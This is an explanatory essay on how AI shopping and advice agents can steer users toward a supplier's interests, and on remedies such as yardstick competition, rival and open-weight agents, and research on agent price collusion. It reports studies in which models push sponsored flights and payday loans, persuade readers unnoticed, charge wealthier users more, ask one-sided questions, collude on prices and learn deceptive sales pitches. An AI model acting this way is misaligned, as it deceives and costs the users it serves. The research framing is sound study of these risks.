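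The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers with well-paid jobs, such as surgeons and lawyers, and to 49% of customers such as warehouse workers and single parents. Income may not explain the whole gap, because the first group was mostly travelling for pleasure and the second for urgent family or work problems. But wealth also affected the recommendations in a later test that stated how much money the customer had. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated that test with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. When the website earned a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 71% of customers with $5,000 and 93% of those with $200,000. At a 20% commission, the figures were 71% and 90%.

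GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the sponsor, but the size of the website's commission made almost no difference to its choices. This old model was much cruder than a careful diverting agent, which would take more when there was more to gain. Most of the newer models that Wu and colleagues tested also responded less consistently to the commission than to the customer's wealth.

Maier and colleagues also ran the original flight test on ten freely downloadable models that were not in the first study. On average, these models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. But that figure depends on which AI model classifies the replies, and two other models put the rate at 65% and 71% for the same replies. An early version of the analysis put it below 5% because the classifying model reached its word limit before giving a verdict. The second test supports the general finding, but the exact percentages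 are rough.

### Payday loans and the website's instructions

One objection to the flight results is that the assistant worked for the website, which had asked it to favour certain airlines. A customer on a booking site may have no more right to undivided loyalty than the car buyers in *Hopcraft*. Wu and colleagues reply that they worded the instruction as a suggestion and left the decision to the model. But "please prioritize" is a fairly clear request, and a model that could recommend only one flight could not satisfy both the website and the customer.

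The objection is less convincing for another of their tests, in which a user in financial trouble, such as someone a few hundred dollars short on rent due in a few days, asked what to do. The instructions named two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and told the model to promote them when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed this instruction exactly would have recommended the lenders only if it thought the user needed them. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while the other nine models in the results did so at least 60% of the time.

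In their version, Maier and colleagues counted all 200 replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as promoting payday loans, but they counted any reply that mentioned a lender or the words "payday loan", even as a warning. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted, but 30 replies are too few to support an estimate that low.

When Wu and colleagues added a line telling the models to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often. Obedience also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

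Even where the objection holds, it only shifts the blame from the model to the supplier. The customer still pays the extra $750 and normally can't see the instructions. If capable models do whatever their supplier asks, how they treat users depends entirely on the supplier's instructions.

Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations through their own instructions. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the customer's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, this worked better than having the website tell the model to put customers first, which only reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

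This advice is easy to follow and useful for anyone booking a flight. It works because the customer knows they want a low price and the model already has the details of both flights. The owner of the family business could also ask for a table of offers, but it would list only the buyers the agent had chosen to contact.

### Two thousand readers choose a book

Flight prices are easy to compare, so customers might catch the models in these tests. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether real people notice when an AI steers them. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and the readers expected to receive their choice. The researchers' software randomly marked a fifth of the books shown to each reader as sponsored.

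Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The neutral version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book the same way. Three other versions tried to persuade readers to choose the sponsored books. One came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

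| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Rating of the experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22% | 12% | 3.85 |
| Neutral chatbot | 27% | 11% | 4.16 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61% | 22% | 4.16 |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 56% | 40% | 4.03 |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 41% | 15% | 4.08 |

Persuasion more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. Without a warning, more than three quarters of the readers it was used on did not notice it. With labels, the share choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61% to 56%. That drop could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of as much as 15 points.

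The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the rest, but they rarely lied. They added caveats to some of the other books and described others in a flat line or two. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average in the unlabelled persuasive version. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives, though this is a correlation and some readers may simply have been easier to persuade.

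The ratings matter most for the question of loyalty. Suppose a reader takes the search page as the benchmark and asks whether the chatbot is better. The answer is yes, by about 0.3 points, and the reader is right to prefer it. But the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one got the same rating, so a high rating gave no clue about which of them a reader had used. A second measure, which averaged four questions about satisfaction, also showed no significant difference between the two. (On that measure, the versions with labels or a hidden aim were not reliably better than search.)

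Ability tests may not help much in detecting such a conflict either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to include advertisements in their answers lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

However, the book experiment doesn't show that the readers lost anything. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, they were about as good as the others. When the researchers offered readers $1 instead of their book, 38% of those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept the book, compared with 30% of those who had used the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. The 38% fell by about five points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. We don't know whether readers would have noticed the steering if the sponsored books had been worse.

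### Higher prices for users who seem rich

An agent can also cost its user money when no sponsor is involved. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the private data of an invented user called Alex. The 32 versions of Alex differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, but all made the same requests, such as for a flight from Denver to Chicago. Depending on the trial, the agent could look up Alex's profile or read Alex's email. It then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200.

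Over 325,000 runs, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of task that gave reliable results. When the models had full access to the user's profile, the average gap in flight prices was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8, $92 for GPT-5.5 and $13 for GPT-5-nano. Nobody had told the models to consider wealth. When they had only the emails, about a third of this gap remained.

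This could be good service, because the more expensive flights were often direct or in a better cabin, and richer people may well prefer them. It is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Models seldom mentioned that they had weighed the price against anything else.

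A price limit in dollars worked better than asking for the cheapest option, and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models. Like the thresholds in delegated choice, the limit gave the agent less room to interpret what the user wanted. Hiding the user's financial data also removed most of the gap, but hiding their job or neighbourhood did not, and sometimes widened it.

Priyanshu and colleagues call this pattern "adversarial delegation", although they don't assume that the agent has any intentions. When Gemini ignores a request for the cheapest flight, the user pays more, but this is a shortfall rather than a diversion because the extra money goes to the airline, not to Google. Similarly, most of what estate agents' clients lost went to the buyers. But a supplier that earned a percentage of each sale, as developers can under Shopify's scheme, would profit when its agent ignored such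 requests, even if it hadn't told the agent to do so.

### Asking the wrong question

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested the more recent GPT-6 Sol and looked at the questions an agent asks before it recommends anything.

One task was to choose between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. The sponsored pair was more comfortable, but the other was better on a second feature. An agent trying to sell the sponsored pair could ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cared about the second feature three times as much as comfort would still truthfully answer "comfort". From that answer, a recommender that knew nothing about the sponsor would reasonably suggest the sponsored pair.

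Li ran 40 such cases with a simulated shopper. The shopper ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time when GPT-6 Sol had no commercial instructions, and just as often when the instructions said that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should remain helpful. The figure rose to 70% only when the instructions told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not about its rival's. Those instructions left the shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

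Another AI model then judged 20 of the conversations that began with a one-sided question. It found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that were clearly worse for the shopper than the best choice. When it judged the questions, however, it flagged all 20 for failing to cover the strengths of both products. An auditor who read only the final answers, rather than the whole conversation, would have missed this problem.

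A mild commercial hint had no effect on GPT-6 Sol, which is encouraging. But the hint came with a reminder to be helpful, and the model only chose the question, so the result can't be compared directly with the flight test. All 40 cases were also variations on one simple template.

### How common is steering in real products?

Researchers built the settings for all of these experiments and wrote the commercial instructions in most of them. The experiments show that a supplier could steer users with an ordinary model and a sentence or two of text, and the book experiment shows that most users wouldn't notice. None tested Dots or Muse as customers use them.

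Companies' statements about their products are more reassuring. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that official documents describe the ads in ChatGPT as labelled and separate, below the answers. Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers won't influence what it says. If ChatGPT's ads work as described, they are more like the sponsored books that the neutral chatbot listed first than the ones the persuasive chatbot promoted. Listing books first had little effect on what readers chose. But these are the companies' own accounts, and they cover advertising rather than everything an agent might do for its supplier.

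The effect of capability on steering is also unclear. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, larger Claude and Gemini models treated customers better than smaller ones, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse. In the experiment with Alex, GPT-5 favoured expensive flights for the rich more strongly than its two smaller versions, but the newer GPT-5.5 did so slightly less than GPT-5.

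None of the models was superhuman in the relevant sense, since a customer could have found the cheaper flight to Mumbai with an ordinary search. Researchers could measure the steering because they knew the best answer. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests whether shopping agents can resist websites designed to sell them the wrong product, also depends on knowing which product in the catalogue is best for the user. When nobody knows the best answer, researchers can still compare an agent's choices with and without a commission. But to learn how often real products steer their users, they would have to run that comparison with the supplier's actual instructions in place.

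## Comparing the agents of rival suppliers

The owner of the family business couldn't tell how far $1.3 million fell short of the best possible price, because their only benchmark came from human advisers. The owner could have another supplier's agent work on the same sale. Muse is free for ordinary use and a Dot costs $20 a month, so a second agent is far cheaper than a second broker. If the two agents are about equally good, each one's result gives the owner an idea of what the other could have achieved.

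### Paying one hospital by another's costs

Economists worked out this idea for regulated monopolies. A regulator can see what a firm spends but not how little it could spend if it tried. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed paying each firm according to the costs of identical firms instead of its own.

Suppose two similar hospitals each perform 1,000 hip operations a year at $20,000 each. Either could cut the cost to $17,000 by spending $1 million a year on better organisation. If a public insurer pays each hospital its own cost per operation, a hospital that reorganises saves $3 million but receives $3 million less from the insurer. It therefore loses the $1 million it spent, so neither hospital will reorganise.

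The insurer could instead pay each hospital the other hospital's cost per operation, plus whatever the other spends on reorganising. A hospital's savings would then no longer reduce its income, so reorganising would leave it $2 million better off, whatever the other hospital does. Both would reorganise, and the insurer's bill would fall from $40 million to $36 million without the insurer having to know that a cost of $17,000 per operation was possible.

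Shleifer's scheme can also allow for differences the regulator can observe, such as one hospital having older patients. He noted that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, already used a very similar scheme when it paid hospitals by type of diagnosis. The rival may not need to be operating yet. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that a regulator with long-term contracts can remove all of a firm's excess profit just by threatening to let in competitors with similar costs.

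The owner of the business could apply the same scheme to agents. If a rival agent finds a buyer at $1.5 million, the owner can tell the first agent's supplier to pay the owner $1.5 million and keep anything above that. The supplier then has a strong incentive to find the buyer at $1.6 million, since it can openly keep the extra $100,000 as a fee instead of diverting it.

### What an offer of $1.5 million proves

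Suppose the first agent sells for $1.3 million, and the owner then learns that a rival's agent had obtained an offer of $1.5 million. That offer proves a shortfall of at least $200,000, though the owner still can't see that the true shortfall is $300,000. The proof holds only if the buyer was bound to honour the offer, because a rival seeking the owner's business has a reason to exaggerate.

The rival's higher offer doesn't show why the first agent did worse. The agent may have diverted the money, or it may have missed a buyer whom the rival happened to find. An owner who sees both offers in time can take the higher one without knowing the cause. The cause matters more if the owner wants to recover the side payment or decide whether to trust the agent again.

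Repeated tasks make it easier to tell whether an agent makes worse choices because it favors its supplier or because it is less skilled. Suppose a family gives two agents the same 200 shopping tasks, and half of the products the first agent picks earn its supplier a commission. If the second agent finds a better deal on 30 of the products that pay a commission and 30 of those that don't, the first agent is probably just less skilled. If it finds a better deal on 50 that pay a commission and only 10 that don't, lack of skill is a poor explanation, unless the products that pay commissions are also harder to shop for.

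A rival's result can prove a shortfall but can't rule one out. If the rival had found only $1.2 million, the first agent's $1.3 million would have looked excellent. Still, when an agent expects a rival to offer $1.5 million, its headroom for diversion falls from $600,000 to $100,000.

### Several agents and no knowledge of the market

A user who has one agent and doesn't know how values are distributed can't be sure of any fixed share of the best achievable value. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi et al.) shows that competition can sometimes replace this knowledge. Each agent proposes one option, the user takes the best proposal, and only the winning agent gains anything. If the agents can see one another's options, the user gets at least the value of the runner-up's best option, because the strongest agent has to match the most that anyone else could offer, as in an open auction.

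Suppose two agents each have their own million options, with the exponential values used in the discussion of thresholds. The best of the two million is worth about 15.1 on average, and the user gets at least 13.7, or 91% of it. With a single agent, the user could do about as well only by setting a threshold of 12.4, which requires knowing the distribution and roughly how many options the agent has examined.

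Competition also restrains an agent that negotiates a worse deal for the user in return for a side payment. In the earlier example of the painting, the best price averaged $6,000, but such an agent left the owner with $1,000 on average. If two agents can reach the same buyers and know what those buyers would pay, an agent that settles for less than the best price loses the sale to the other. The owner then gets $6,000 on average.

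However, the agents need to be of similar ability. If one agent could get $1.6 million for the business and its nearest rival $1.1 million, competition guarantees the owner only $1.1 million. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when one agent is much more capable than the others, a user who doesn't know the distribution can lose almost all of the best option's value.

For equally able agents, they show that the average loss is at most half of the highest possible value with two agents, and at most about 37% with many. This limit is relative to the highest possible value rather than the best option available, so it guarantees little when good options are rare. In more ordinary cases the loss is far smaller. If two agents each have 100 options with values spread evenly between zero and $1 million, then on average the best option is worth about $995,000 and the user gets at least $985,000.

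That result depends on the agents seeing each other's options. If they can't see them, and they gain most from the options the user values least, each may do best by proposing its worst option for the user. A better proposal would raise its chance of winning, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gain from winning. The user in the same example could then get as little as $15,000 on average.

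A user can reduce this danger by showing each agent the other's best proposal and inviting it to offer a better one, until neither does. The user should also say in advance which agent will win a tie, because if a coin toss decides, an agent may settle for a poor proposal that still has some chance of winning.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) considers users who do know the distribution. If *k* agents all have the same kinds of options, users can apply a simple threshold to secure a share of the best value that approaches 100% as *k* grows. The shortfall is at most a constant times (ln *k*)/*k*. Hajiaghayi and colleagues had a similar result, but it required every option to come from the same distribution and that distribution's shape to meet certain conditions.

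This improvement comes mostly from the larger pool of options rather than from competition. The guarantee holds even if every agent wants to give the user as little as it can while keeping some chance of winning. With many similar agents, the user can set the threshold so high that any one agent rarely has more than one acceptable option, yet some agent almost always has one. An agent with only one acceptable option has no better one to pass over. This helps less in a market with three or four suppliers, and if one agent holds all the good options, no rule can guarantee more than half.

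### Drug makers whose interests cancel out

Competition might also protect users who want advice, even if every supplier is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models made or sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies sell rival drugs for the same illness. Each cares about the patient's benefit, but adds a bonus of 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and a penalty of 0.3 when she prescribes its rival's. Neither company's interests match the doctor's, but the average of the two does, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

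The general condition is that some weighted mix of the suppliers' interests comes close to the user's. Write *u* for what an outcome is worth to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for what it is worth to each of *k* suppliers. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the world

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

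The number ε is the largest mismatch between the mix and the user's interest. For the two drug companies, it is zero.

The suppliers and the user then play a game. Each supplier first commits to a model, which fixes how it will respond in any conversation. The user works out how well each model would serve her on average and uses only the best one. In an equilibrium, no supplier would gain by changing its model while the others kept theirs. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user's average result is within 2ε of what she would get from a perfectly aligned supplier, one that wants exactly what she wants.

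In the drug example, suppose the doctor uses the first company's model, which recommends that company's drug to everyone, although half the patients would do better on the other. The second company can get her to switch by offering a model that recommends the right drug to each patient. The patients benefit, and the second company sells to half of them instead of none, so the market with the biased model was not in equilibrium.

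The proof generalises this argument. Let *a* be the user's average result with an aligned supplier's model, and let *v* be her result in equilibrium. Suppose that *v* is less than *a* − 2ε.

1. Any supplier could offer the aligned model. The user would choose it, and the outcome would be the same whichever supplier had offered it.
2. In equilibrium no supplier gains by doing this, so each supplier does at least as well now as it would under the aligned model. The same must then be true of the weighted mix of their interests.
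3. Leaving out the constant, which cancels, the mix is worth at most *v* + ε now and at least *a* − ε under the aligned model.

Therefore *a* − ε ≤ *v* + ε, so *v* is at least *a* − 2ε, which contradicts the starting assumption. If the aligned model would score 0.90 and ε is 0.02, the user gets at least 0.86.

This proof relies on suppliers caring, as drug makers do, about what the user does even when she uses someone else's model. A supplier that earns a commission only on sales through its own agent mainly wants the user to choose that agent. That motive may make competition fiercer, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The cancellation fails if all the suppliers want the same thing, such as more prescriptions of any kind.

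### How likely is the mix to match?

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold by chance. If each supplier tries to build an aligned model and misses in a random direction, the errors average out. But this may take many suppliers. With ten possible actions and ten states of the world, their formula requires about 1,660 independent models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.05. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is conservative and weights every model equally.

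In their experiments, a well-chosen mix needed far fewer. They gave one model, GPT-4.1 mini, 100 differently worded instructions and had each version rate 1,000 moral scenarios and a set of films. They then looked for the mix that best matched the model's ratings under the original instructions (for the scenarios) or average human ratings (for the films). The best mix used about 18 versions for the scenarios and about 26 for the films, and its average squared error was 52% and 75% lower, respectively, than that of the best single version. A plain average did much worse than the best mix, and for films it was worse than the best single version. In a third test, mixes of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

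These results make the condition more plausible for differences of opinion than for commercial bias, which none of the tests included. The tests also measured average error, but the theorem requires a close match for every outcome that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned model.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game with up to six suppliers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second supplier greatly improved the user's outcome, which is encouraging for a market with few rivals.

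### One model for everyone or one for each user

Real suppliers serve many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares suppliers that can tailor their models to each user with suppliers that must offer everyone the same model.

Suppose a fact about two rival drugs would help both hospital doctors and family doctors. If hospital doctors learned it, company A would gain $1 million in sales and company B would lose $2 million. If family doctors learned it, B would gain $1 million and A would lose $2 million. When the companies can tailor models to each group, A tells the hospital doctors and B tells the family doctors, so everyone learns the fact. But if each company has to use one model for everyone, neither reveals it, because it would lose $2 million from one group and gain only $1 million from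 the other.

Collina and colleagues prove that this difference is general. They assume that each supplier's interest is roughly a sum of separate interests in each user, and that a mix of the suppliers' interests in a user approximates what that user wants. Under this condition, if suppliers can personalise, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned model. Without personalisation, the same condition allows equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful. A stronger condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee. In a test on opinion polls, the errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one.

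This is a surprising argument in favour of personal agents, since Priyanshu and colleagues found that agents with access to a user's profile recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. But their experiment had no rival supplier competing for the user. In the drug example, tailored models leave each company $1 million worse off than if both stayed silent, because neither can stop the other from telling its customers.

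The comparison is again limited to what rivals can match, because it assumes an aligned model that uses only information every supplier has. A supplier with an insight that no rival shares can therefore withhold it, or use it for its own benefit, without violating the guarantee.

### What the user has to be able to measure

Both papers assume that users know how well each model would serve them, ask it the right questions and draw the right conclusions from its answers. A doctor with hundreds of patients might learn which model gives the best advice, but a family that sells one business can't. A consumer organisation could help by making identical purchases through every supplier's agent, as Schwarz and colleagues did with brokers, and publishing the results.

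Offers and prices are much easier to compare than advice. Two agents asked to buy the same shoes will each return a price, and the user can take the lower one. But the comparison can interfere with the task. If two agents are trying to sell the same business, a buyer who hears from both may wait for one to undercut the other.

The theorems also assume that a supplier commits to its model before the user chooses. But suppliers update their models often, so a supplier could serve users well during a trial period and divert once they have settled in. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may fit less well as agents begin to adapt over time.

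Occasional checks would help against this. If a user also gives a random tenth of 200 purchases to a rival agent, an agent that diverts on all of them will be compared about 20 times and can't predict on which purchases. This requires only 20 extra searches. An agent that diverts only on rare, large transactions would probably escape detection, so the user should always compare those.

Finally, the rivals have to act independently. Bechtel and Dughmi assume in their full 2024 paper that agents talk only to the user and can't collude.

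### An open-weight model as a yardstick

A user who doesn't trust any supplier can run an agent of their own. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own or rented computers. The user then writes the instructions, and no company needs to earn a commission on what the agent chooses. In the flight test, the preference for sponsored airlines came from the website's instructions, which a user running their own model would leave out. The user can also show their agent private documents without sending them to the supplier they are checking.

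Open-weight models tend to be some months behind the best closed ones, and the length of this lag determines the headroom. Suppose the best price that a leading agent could get for the family business rises steadily from $1.0 million to $1.6 million over two years, or by $25,000 a month. At the end of that period, a model three months behind could get $1.525 million, and one six months behind could get $1.45 million. The headroom would then be $75,000 or $150,000, compared with $600,000 if the owner relied on human advisers. With an open-weight model for comparison, the headroom also stays the same for as long as the lag does.

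However, the same lag lets the agent divert more when progress is faster. If the achievable price rose by $100,000 a month, the agent could divert $300,000, as much as it did in the original sale, and still match a rival model three months behind.

A model that is only three months behind on standard tests could be further behind at selling a business. A supplier's agent may also have advantages besides a better model, such as access to more shops or enough computing power to contact thousands of buyers. And a developer could train a model to prefer the developer's own products before publishing the weights, and the user's instructions might not remove that preference.

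But an open-weight agent doesn't have to be as good as the supplier's agent overall to be useful. If it finds just one buyer willing to pay more than $1.3 million, the owner knows that the supplier's agent fell short.

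## Collusion and other ways the comparison of rivals can fail

Suppose the owner of the family business asks two rival agents to find a buyer, and both return with offers of $1.3 million. Even though the matching offers will probably convince the owner that the business is worth about that much, both could be $300,000 too low for any of four reasons. The agents' suppliers may have agreed not to compete (explicit collusion). The agents may have learned to compete less hard without any agreement (what economists call tacit collusion). A third party may be paying both suppliers to favour the same buyer. Or the suppliers may be competing hard, but only over things the owner can see.

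### Students who ran monopolies

Shleifer himself warned that firms could defeat yardstick competition by colluding. If the two hospitals in the earlier example both refused to economise, neither would lose money for having high costs.

*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 29 pairs of students at Tilburg University. Each pair played 50 rounds as monopolists in separate markets. In every round, both students chose a cost level from 0 to 25 at the same time. They earned points for profit and for "slack", which represented the easy life of a manager who doesn't have to cut costs. For 16 pairs, each student's price cap was the other student's cost, as in Shleifer's scheme. For the other 13, the cap was the average of the two costs.

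| | Price limit: the other's cost | Price limit: average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Cost level if they compete | 4 | 13.1 |
| Points each per round if they compete | 144 | 353 |
| Points each per round if they collude | 400 | 400 |
| Average rounds of full collusion, out of 50 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Predicted welfare if they compete (share of maximum) | 100% | 91% |
| Actual welfare (share of maximum) | 76% | 88% |

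Shleifer's scheme should have produced the best possible result, but it did worse than the average, probably because competition under it leaves firms so little that they have a strong reason to collude. A student who betrayed a colluding partner would gain 144 points in that round, but would lose 256 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating. The same problem could arise when comparing superhuman agents. If rivalry would cut what each supplier can divert from $600,000 to almost nothing, the suppliers have a lot to gain by colluding.

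The experimenters let students at the University of Groningen and a nearby college chat anonymously before each round, so the students could also make explicit agreements. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017), in *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition*, found that adding equal-sized firms can make collusion easier, and that unequal sizes make it harder. In their companion paper, *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (2015), three equal firms colluded fully in 72% of rounds and two equal firms in 56% when the price limit was the average cost, weighted by size. Three firms with a half, a third and a sixth of the market colluded fully in 34%.

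A third firm didn't make an agreement harder to keep, though we might have expected it to. This may be because competition among three equal firms would leave each of them worse off than competition between two. Either way, a user can't assume that a third, equally large supplier will break up a cartel.

The two teams got different results for Shleifer's scheme. Across five market structures, Dijkstra and colleagues found slightly lower prices under it than under the weighted average, although the difference was only marginally significant. Prices were higher under Shleifer's scheme only with two equal firms, the case that Potters and colleagues had studied, and that difference could be due to chance.

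The worst results came from limiting every firm's price to the lowest cost in the group. Prices averaged 11.65, close to the 12 that full collusion would have produced. The firms hardly needed to collude, because the most efficient firm set its own limit and gained nothing by lowering its cost. A user who judges agents by the best result any agent achieved makes the same mistake with the leading agent, which is then compared only with itself. Each agent should instead have to match what the others achieved.

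### Agents that raise prices without being told to

Companies that agree to fix prices break the law, and any employee who knows about it can report them. But AI agents may reach such agreements without instructions from their companies. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI sellers could send one another messages. In one market, the agents agreed at the outset to fix prices without being instructed to cooperate.

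Tacit collusion leaves even less evidence, and competition law may not cover it. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple trial-and-error programs, called Q-learners, can learn to keep prices high in a simulated market and to punish a rival that cuts its price. However, the programs had to train for a long time first, so some economists doubted that real companies would use them.

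Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing firms for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate. Prices consistently ended above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a single monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

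The researchers then rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set higher prices than it had before, which suggests that concern about price wars was part of the cause.

Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79, compared with $1.47 under competition and $1.92 under a monopoly. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which the agents settled near the monopoly price in three of five markets and stayed above it in the other two. Replacing one of the colluding agents with a fresh copy usually ended the pattern, but only because the new copy opened with an even higher price. A user who switches suppliers to break up a cartel might likewise fail to restore competition.

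A supplier could also encourage collusion without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised agents' instructions to increase profit. The agents' tacit collusion became more stable and carried over to markets with different demand.

### Is anyone enforcing these prices?

A high price doesn't prove collusion. In a true cartel, prices stay high because members expect the others to retaliate if they undercut them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for retaliation by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy, while the original market continues at 1.81.

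Of nine untrained language models that set prices in these tests, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Most of the others followed rules that gave little weight to the market, and the currency unit influenced several. The researchers also trained a small model against different rivals. One version learned to keep prices high because its rival copied every cut, and another learned to copy cuts itself. Two copies of either version could earn the same cartel profits, but only copies of the second would retaliate, and only in four of nine training runs.

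This difference matters to a user looking for a better deal. If high prices are only a habit, one supplier that competes can win customers without starting a price war, but if rivals will retaliate, that supplier may decide competing isn't worth it.

How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheaper of two identical products wins every sale, so competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

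All of these agents set prices for sellers. A personal agent works for the user, and the nearest equivalent to its price is the part of the headroom it diverts. Rivals can't look that up as they could a shop's price. Two suppliers could still end up diverting similar amounts, but each would need some way to tell how good a deal the other was giving its users.

### When every supplier wants the same thing

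Suppliers don't need to collude if someone pays them to make the same choice. Suppose a user is choosing between coat A, which is worth 0.7 to the user, and coat B, which is worth 0.6. In the first case, one supplier gains 0.3 when the user buys B, and the other loses 0.3 because it has a deal with the maker of A. In the second case, a shopping platform pays both suppliers a commission worth 0.3 on B.

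| | Coat A | Coat B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **Opposite interests:** first supplier | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second supplier | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two suppliers | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **Identical interests:** each supplier | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two suppliers | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The side benefits cancelled for the two drug companies because their interests were opposed. If the suppliers' interests are identical, both prefer B, and any mix of their interests also favors B, even with a hundred suppliers. Collina and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it protects the user much less. The closest match between the suppliers' interests and the user's is off by 0.15, and the guarantee allows the user to lose twice that, which is the whole 0.3.

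This could happen if the developers of most shopping agents joined the same commission scheme, such as Shopify's. A user could ask five agents, get the same answer from each and take that as confirmation.

Competition for users could still break the pattern. Suppose one supplier would earn $18 a month in commissions from a user's purchases, while another refuses commissions but charges $20 a month. The second supplier earns more if its better recommendations win that user. But the user has to notice that the recommendations are better, and the improvement has to be worth the fee. An open-weight agent that the user runs themselves is also a useful check.

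Other shared interests, such as collecting data and making it difficult for users to leave, are harder to avoid. An agent that asks for access to a user's whole inbox will look normal if its rivals ask for the same thing.

### Competing over what users can see

Suppliers that compete fiercely can still serve users badly if users choose between them on the wrong evidence. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over customers, voters and social media readers. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

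The paper's best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both numbers are for the same model, Llama, but the 6.3% comes from one version of the training and the 14% from another. With both versions, Llama's pitches won about 56% of contests against those of the untrained model. The rate of misleading pitches rose by 6% with the first version and by 14% with the second. These increases are relative to a low starting rate, so the 14% rise means that 2.6% of pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3%.

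The other model, Qwen, misled customers more often after training but won hardly any more sales, so deception and sales didn't always rise together. On the social media task, Llama spread less disinformation after either kind of training. Still, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across the three tasks, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Real people also chose the trained Llama's pitches 520 times out of 925.

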